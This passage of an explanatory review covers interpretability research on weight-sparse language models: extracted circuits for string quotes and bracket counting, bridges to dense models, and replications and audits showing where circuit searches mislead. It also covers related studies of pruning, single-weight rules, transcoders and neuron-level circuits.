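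4. A positive result makes the model close the string with a double quote, and a negative one with a single quote.

For example, suppose the match between query and key scores 8 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so the opening quote receives 2,981 / (2,981 + 20), or 99%, of the attention, and the words inside the string have little effect.

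The query seemed to be the same whatever the text. To check this, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value for all the training data. The model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Treating the query as constant is therefore a reasonable but imperfect simplification.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but this task uses only nine of them, and the others may serve different purposes. At least one node in the circuit keeps its meaning on ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Other nodes are less consistent.

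### A circuit that predicted a mistake

Another task asks whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it is inside another list. The model handles this in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates three residual channels that act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head averages the detectors' signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to another channel. The model treats this average as the depth of nesting.
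3. A second attention head responds only if the average is above a threshold, and then makes the model write two closing brackets.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 1/20 = 0.05, and a nested list with two has 2/20 = 0.10, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 2/40 = 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model should wrongly write only one closing bracket.

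Gao and colleagues found this mistake in the full model as well as in the extracted circuit. As the lists grew longer, the signal weakened and the model began to fail. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list. The extra bracket raised the average, which made the model write two closing brackets.

This is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count, because the explanation predicted how the model would behave on new inputs. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same averaging method, but small models could also fail on long lists for other reasons.

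The explanation is less complete than the one for quotes. Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit by hand, leaving out parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two signals to compensate.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. The table shows how many edges connect the parts of each circuit to the rest of the network.

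| Circuit | Parts described | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out |

Gao and colleagues hope someone could find the string circuit by following its edges, without knowing the task in advance. They think this would be difficult for the other two circuits. A person inspecting a model for unexpected behaviour would not have a list of tasks to start from.

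### What remains hard to read

Some neurons in the sparse models still have several purposes, especially in circuits for harder tasks, and some concepts are spread over several nodes. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model. It might also disappear in much wider models. The sparse models have thousands of channels, while tools for separating concepts in dense models often use millions of features.

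OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied one of these models and, for about 15% of its nonzero weights, could reliably describe when the weight matters. The share was 1.5% or less in two dense models.

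Sparser models are not easier to understand by every measure. Gao and colleagues also tested whether each node in a circuit could work as a simple switch with only two values, which would remove the need to explain differences in how strongly it activates. The results were noisy, but for a model of a given total size, more nonzero weights generally made this easier, even though they also made circuits larger. Some nodes that failed the test were still understandable, such as one in the bracket circuit that has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

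Activation sparsity could also explain some of the models' readability. Gao and colleagues found that a moderate amount helped in addition to weight sparsity, but too much worsened the trade-off between ability and circuit size. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) studies activation sparsity without weight sparsity. In its small model, trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time.

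In the readability test, a language model described what activates a neuron, and its description was used to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 67% for an equally wide dense model, compared with 50% for guessing. Neurons can therefore become more readable without losing any connections.

Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes this as a challenge. When they announced the work, Gao and colleagues said their long-term goal was a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020.

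This size limit might matter less for agents, whose networks are usually much smaller. But it may be harder to define small, separate tasks for a robot that constantly adjusts several joints than for a model that chooses between two tokens.

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Understanding a sparse model doesn't necessarily explain a dense one, even if they perform equally well. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model that was trained further to make its attention sparse. Its circuits overlapped with those of the original by only about 40–50%, so the additional training had partly reorganized how the model worked.

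Gao and colleagues tried to keep a sparse model aligned with an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with a set of bridges between the two, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's channels and a decoder that translates in the other direction.

Training adds three goals to the usual one of predicting text:

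- Each translation should closely match the other model's actual activity.
- If the dense model processes the first layers and the sparse model takes over, the final prediction should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model starts and the dense model takes over.

Ideally, the two models would be interchangeable at every layer. With eight layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model handles each layer. Gao and colleagues trained only on combinations that switch from one model to the other once.

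They then used the bridges to change the dense model's behaviour. Suppose a channel in the sparse model is 2 for a double quote and −2 for a single one. To make a double quote look like a single one, the channel has to change by −4. If the decoder's weights from this channel to two of the dense model's channels are 0.1 and −0.3, those two channels change by −0.4 and 1.2.

Making this kind of change for the quote task made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In another task, the model has to write a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True". Changing one channel made the dense model more likely to write a colon in the wrong place, but the effect was weaker.

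The bridges therefore captured something the dense model uses. But the evidence comes from two tasks and one small, four-layer dense model, and the researchers picked the channels by hand. Changing a channel also shows only that it influences the answer, not that the dense model calculates the answer in the same way as the sparse model.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each dense weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB, instead of training a separate sparse model. This puts intermediate units between the layer's inputs and outputs, each with only a few connections on either side.

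They applied this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model and adjusted the remaining weights. For comparison, they used Gao and colleagues' method to train a sparse model with about the same number of nonzero weights.

| | Decomposed GPT-2 | Trained sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 26.8 million | 26.8 million |
| Text used | 21 million tokens | 2,884 million tokens |
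| Loss | 3.44 | 3.45 |

The comparison of training text leaves out the text GPT-2 was originally trained on, so the saving applies only if a dense model already exists. The two models' circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the trained sparse model's circuit did little or no harm, so the circuit was not necessary. But that model was only about 68% sparse and had no activation sparsity, so these results provide little evidence about Gao and colleagues' much sparser models.

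### Sparsity without rewiring

Gao and colleagues compared sparse models with dense ones and with each other. They also tried another way of choosing which weights to remove, and it gave slightly worse predictions. But they didn't train a model with a fixed mask, so their results can't show whether rewiring matters.

Experiments on small classifiers suggest that some of the benefit doesn't depend on rewiring. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split each neuron of a partly trained network into several and divided its incoming connections among them. They removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of weights constant, then kept the mask fixed for the rest of training.

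In one test, a network had to detect whether any of eight groups of four inputs was completely on. A dense network with eight neurons was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised this to 88.7%, and splitting them so that each group's inputs stayed together raised it to 99.4%.

Kong and colleagues attribute the random split's success to the number of inputs two groups need to interfere. If each new neuron keeps half of the inputs, the chance that it keeps all eight inputs of two groups is about (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of such collisions falls to about 1/128 of its original value. A single group needs only four inputs at the same neuron, so it is much more likely to stay together.

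They measured the effect on the features with a score called capacity. If wᵢ lists the weights from feature i to all the neurons, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. Two features of equal strength each have a capacity of 1 if they use entirely separate neurons, and 1/2 if they have identical weights. Splitting neurons raised the total capacity, and accuracy tended to rise with it.

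The gains were largest when the original network had very few neurons. On photographs from 100 classes, which a larger network had already converted into features, random splitting raised accuracy from 57.0% to 71.5% when the original network had four neurons, but only from 88.6% to 89.2% when it had 16. Networks whose new neurons could share inputs generally did worse than those whose new neurons could not, and sometimes worse than the dense network.

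Kong and colleagues also tried rewiring the split networks with random regrowth, as in SET. This improved accuracy by a further 4.5% with four original neurons and 0.5% with 16, but much of the total improvement came from spreading the same number of weights over more neurons. It is unknown whether the same holds for the readability of language models, since they measured accuracy and interference in small classifiers and did not extract circuits.

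## Replications and audits of the interpretability claim

A circuit can be small and easy to follow but still misdescribe the model it came from. Gao and colleagues wrote that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces a node's activation with its value on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if a node only records that a string opened with a double quote, its activation from a different double-quoted string should work just as well.

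The replication that cast doubt on their circuits used simpler checks, and these were enough to expose several kinds of error.

### Smaller circuits on most tasks

The replication used small sparse and dense transformers trained on simple stories. It searched for circuits for three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** after a phrase such as "when Rita went home", predict "she".
- **Names:** after "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", predict "her", which refers to the first person.
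- **Questions:** decide whether a sentence ends with a question mark or a full stop.

At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. Circuit size here is the number of nodes, which avoids the built-in advantage that sparse models have in Gao and colleagues' edge counts.

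The replication also set dropped nodes to zero instead of fixing them at their average activation (mean ablation), because this usually gave much smaller circuits. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Some of the errors below may therefore be less common in Gao and colleagues' circuits.

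### Circuits that mislead

One check used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a phrase with a male name and "when" after a phrase with a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, so the search must have built the circuit from parts that normally do something else. Edge-popup similarly makes an untrained image classifier accurate just by choosing which random weights to keep.

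Circuits for the real tasks could also work differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the person's name. The pronoun circuit contained no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the head's value nodes responded strongly to names and barely to other words. Suppose the name has a value of 5 and nine other tokens have a value of 0. A head that attends only to the name outputs 5, and one that averages all ten tokens outputs 0.5. Both outputs have the right sign, but the circuit doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

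Some nodes played different roles in the circuit and the full model. One was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another detected questions in the circuit, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not distinguish questions from statements.

The clearest failure came from the names task. During the search, the two people in each prompt always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. On a prompt with two women, such as "when Rita was at the store, Mia urged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

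When a prompt mentioned two people of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it could not have relied mainly on the second rule. The search was run 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they had found the wrong rule. Testing them only on the original prompts could not have exposed this mistake.

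### The normalization loophole

Layer normalization can make a small circuit look better than it is, because only the relative size of the signals matters after rescaling.

In a simplified example, the full model's residual stream has a component of 3 for the correct answer and 4 for everything else. Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing by this length leaves 0.6 for the correct answer. Suppose a circuit keeps only a tenth of the evidence for the correct answer, or 0.3, and 0.1 for everything else. Its residual stream has a length of about 0.32, so dividing by this length gives about 0.95 for the correct answer, which is stronger than the full model's 0.6.

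Freezing the normalization closes this loophole by making the circuit divide by the full model's length of 5, which leaves only 0.06 for the correct answer. In the replication, circuits with frozen normalization had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Freezing doesn't solve the whole problem, though. On the names task, it made circuits generalize better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

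### Removing nodes at random

Another weakness comes from removing everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit add 3 and −3 to the output. Removing both changes nothing, so the circuit seems complete, although removing either one alone would change the output by 3.

One proposed remedy is to remove random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. If each of these two nodes has a 50% chance of removal, half the tests remove exactly one of them, which exposes the missing part. A stricter version has an adversary choose the most damaging subset. The adversary needs limits, such as using one subset for a whole batch of inputs, or it might exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

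The replication shows that the search for circuits is unreliable, but not that training with few weights is a bad idea. A better search might confirm that sparse models have smaller circuits, or show that part of the difference came from the search itself. Some of Gao and colleagues' explanations have better support. Their account of bracket counting predicted mistakes that the full model then made, a test that circuits with the wrong pronoun rule would have failed.

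### Pruned image classifiers under stricter tests

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) guarded against several of these problems when comparing dense and pruned image transformers. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. Normalization always divided by at least the full model's scale, which closed the loophole above. Because a less accurate circuit can be smaller, Zhang also trimmed the dense and pruned models' circuits until they agreed equally well with their own models.

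Each circuit covered the model's decision about one of 100 classes. Zhang pruned the classifier after training, mainly with Wanda, which removes a weight if its magnitude multiplied by its typical input is small. Further training then restored some of the lost accuracy. In the table, modularity measures how much more cleanly the network's weights divide into groups than those of a shuffled copy.

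| | Dense | 70% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit weights, share of remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Pruning made the weights more modular, but the pruned models' circuits had slightly more nodes than the dense model's. They contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models. Removing the limit on normalization made the dense model's circuits much less faithful and the 90% sparse model's only slightly less faithful, so a comparison without the limit would have made pruning look more helpful.

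Zhang then tested whether the circuits contained the weights each class depends on. After pruning to 70% sparsity without further training, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights inside the alligator circuit found in the dense model brought it back to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability of the correct class on a logarithmic scale. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. This is good evidence that the circuits matter to the full model, because the search for them never used the pruning damage.

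The study also included a dense model that received the same further training without pruning. This training alone made individual neurons worse at distinguishing classes. If the pruned model had been compared only with the original, that change would have looked like an effect of pruning.

Zhang suggests that a network trained under a sparsity limit can adapt its structure to that limit, whereas pruning a finished network removes weights from a structure that formed without one. This could explain why Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits and Zhang didn't, but nobody in either study trained the same image transformer both ways. Agents pruned gradually during training fall between the two cases, since they start dense but keep learning as they lose connections.

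### When does a single weight matter?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined individual nonzero weights from the models' MLP layers instead of searching for circuits. For each weight, they looked for a simple rule describing when it matters.

For each weight, they compared the model's predictions with and without it. They gave a language model the places in the text where the predictions changed most, and it wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python programs. A rule might say that the current token is "import" or "from". Two scores test such a rule:

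recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the rule holds − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the rule fails − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. With the weight active only at "import" and "from", the loss is 2.001, so recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. With the weight active everywhere else, the loss is 2.009 and the inverse score is 0.1. The rule therefore identifies most of the places where the weight is useful.

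The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and it must be at least 0.75. The rule must also hold for no more than half of the text, since a rule that always holds would get a perfect score without explaining anything. This limit is generous, because a rule covering 40% of the text could pass if about 80% of the weight's effect happened to fall there.

A rule might fit accidental details of the text used to write it, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested it on new text. In the strictest test, the rule's average score over ten further samples had to reach 0.75 and be clearly distinguishable from noise. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The story models come from the replication, and Pythia-70m is a small general-purpose language model.

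| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a short description of their use. This range matches none of the columns, so it probably reflects a looser test or a different selection of weights. The last column is more reliable because its rules had to work repeatedly on new text.

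The two story models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Code is full of fixed words and symbols, which may make simple rules easier to find in Gao and colleagues' code model than in Pythia. For every million possible weights, the sparse story model has about 20,000 nonzero ones, of which about 1,900 pass and 18,000 don't. In the dense story model, about 15,000 pass and 985,000 don't. Sparse training therefore leaves fewer explained weights, but also far fewer unexplained ones.

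Most weights have no reliable rule, possibly for different reasons. Some have so little effect that noise dominates the measurement. Others may respond to something the rules can't easily express, such as whether a word refers to a person or whether a string is still open. The rest may have no simple role. Among weights with a large effect in the sparse models, about a quarter passed the strictest test. Failing the test doesn't prove a weight is meaningless, so the pass rates are a lower limit on what a better set of rules could explain.

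Even a successful rule specifies only when a weight matters, without explaining what the weight does. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers, among other things, but they don't explain how later layers use the neuron's output.

### A model with known neurons

Researchers can't easily tell whether a method has found a model's real features without knowing what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues proposed their sparse story model as a testbed because only 8 neurons per MLP layer can be active for each token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most 8 known contributions, which a method for finding features should recover.

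The researchers compared two such methods. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's output from a few features, while a transcoder learns to calculate that output from the layer's input. For each real neuron, they measured how closely the direction of its contribution matched that of the most similar learned feature, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The average was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder also did better with other settings and types of sparsity, so its advantage did not depend on having the same form as the layer.

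The testbed also shows how neurons can become harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse one with 8,192. Each dense neuron was linked mainly to about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined signals for body parts, verbs after "they", words that follow "together" and expressions of time. Fitting the same function into fewer neurons therefore mixed unrelated concepts, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Pruning that removes whole neurons might have a similar effect if the network still has to perform the same function.

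The model's circuits were small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons preserved 95% of this probability, and removing those neurons reduced the probability to about a fifth of its original value. In 14 of 15 further examples, the search found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that met the 95% target, and the median circuit had 12.

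Each of these circuits explains only one prediction. The search set all other neurons to zero, as the replication did, so it may have some of the same weaknesses. Knowing which neurons the model has doesn't reveal which circuit it uses.

### Finding the useful weights in a dense model

If a dense model contains a sparse set of useful weights hidden among useless ones, researchers might recover that set without training a sparse model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic, an AI company, tested this idea in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

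One study trained a dense transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights, then rewrote it as direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. These connections, called virtual weights, are products of the model's original matrices. Because the model has about 331 million virtual weights computed from far fewer original weights, some of them are interference weights, which do nothing useful or make the predictions worse.

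For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Reading the circuit from its largest weights would therefore be misleading.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each connection. Its helpfulness is the rise in loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

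effectiveness = ½ · average of Var(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the connection adds to each output token's score, and the variance weights the tokens by their predicted probabilities. If a connection adds a to the score of only one token, which has probability p, the variance is a² · p · (1 − p). A connection that adds 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008, while one that adds 1 to a token with probability 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it raises the score of a token that the rest of the model makes very improbable.

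Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest virtual weights instead raised the loss more at every sparsity level. Magnitude pruning of an agent removes weights that training adjusts individually, whereas virtual weights are by-products of several matrices, so this result doesn't show that magnitude pruning is a poor choice for an agent.

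Even at 85% sparsity, about 50 million virtual weights remained, 17 times as many as the original model had weights. When Turner and colleagues kept only about as many virtual weights as the original model had weights, the model performed badly. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights had positive average helpfulness. Interference is therefore real, but removing it did not reveal a small set of meaningful weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same model might look much sparser if described with different units.

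The sparse weight decomposition by Yan and colleagues creates such units by splitting a dense matrix into two sparse ones. They decomposed GPT-2 and also replaced a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model. The resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from a transcoder to preserve or disrupt the same behaviour. Splitting a matrix into two dense ones gave circuits with more connections, partly because each unit in that design connects to every input and output. The experiment shows that sparse connections can be added to part of a large trained model, but not that the whole model becomes understandable.

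### Do ordinary models already have sparse circuits?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge the assumption that dense models need new units. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" or "The parent is".

They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the answer, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed the rest at their average activations. Two measures show how well such a circuit accounts for the model's preference for the correct verb:

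faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − baseline) / (preference of the full model − baseline)

completeness = (preference without the circuit − baseline) / (preference of the full model − baseline)

The baseline is the preference when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the full model's preference is 4 and the baseline is 0, a circuit that gives 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. If removing the circuit leaves a preference of 0.4, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so despite its name, completeness is better when it is lower.

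About 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both measures, which is about as few units as in the best circuits made from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier studies had found dense models much less sparse partly because they examined an MLP layer's output, which combines the contributions of many neurons. Examining the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

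Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful, including groups related to Texas and to capitals. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, which supports the group's proposed role. Changing the group for the general idea of a state did not alter the model's top answer.

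These results weaken the case for training sparse models just to find a small set of important neurons, but they don't show that dense circuits are equally easy to understand. In the verb task, preserving a little over 80% of the model's preference required about 100,000 connections between neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues' string circuit has nine edges. The tasks and models are too different for this comparison to be a fair measure of the benefit of sparsity, but it shows that few neurons can still have a great many connections. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain what the attention layers do.

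Here too, fixing all other neurons at once could hide effects that cancel out. The risk may be lower than in the replication, because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by estimated influence instead of training a mask to get the right answer. They also tested the Texas and capital neurons by changing activations in the full model, which is better evidence than the circuit's performance alone.

### Which parts of the claim hold up?

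The claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret has the strongest support. It held in tests on new text and in a comparison between two models with the same architecture and training data, although most weights still have no reliable explanation.

The evidence for smaller circuits is weaker. The replication mostly confirmed the finding for models trained with few weights, but it used a search method that can produce spurious circuits. Zhang's stricter comparison found no such benefit from pruning an already trained image classifier. The missing experiment would compare sparse-trained and dense language models using a search that also tests new inputs and random removals.

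Researchers have to establish each circuit's faithfulness separately, by testing whether the circuit predicts what the full model does on new inputs. None of these studies examined an agent. A circuit that predicts what an agent does in familiar situations might fail to do so in a new one.
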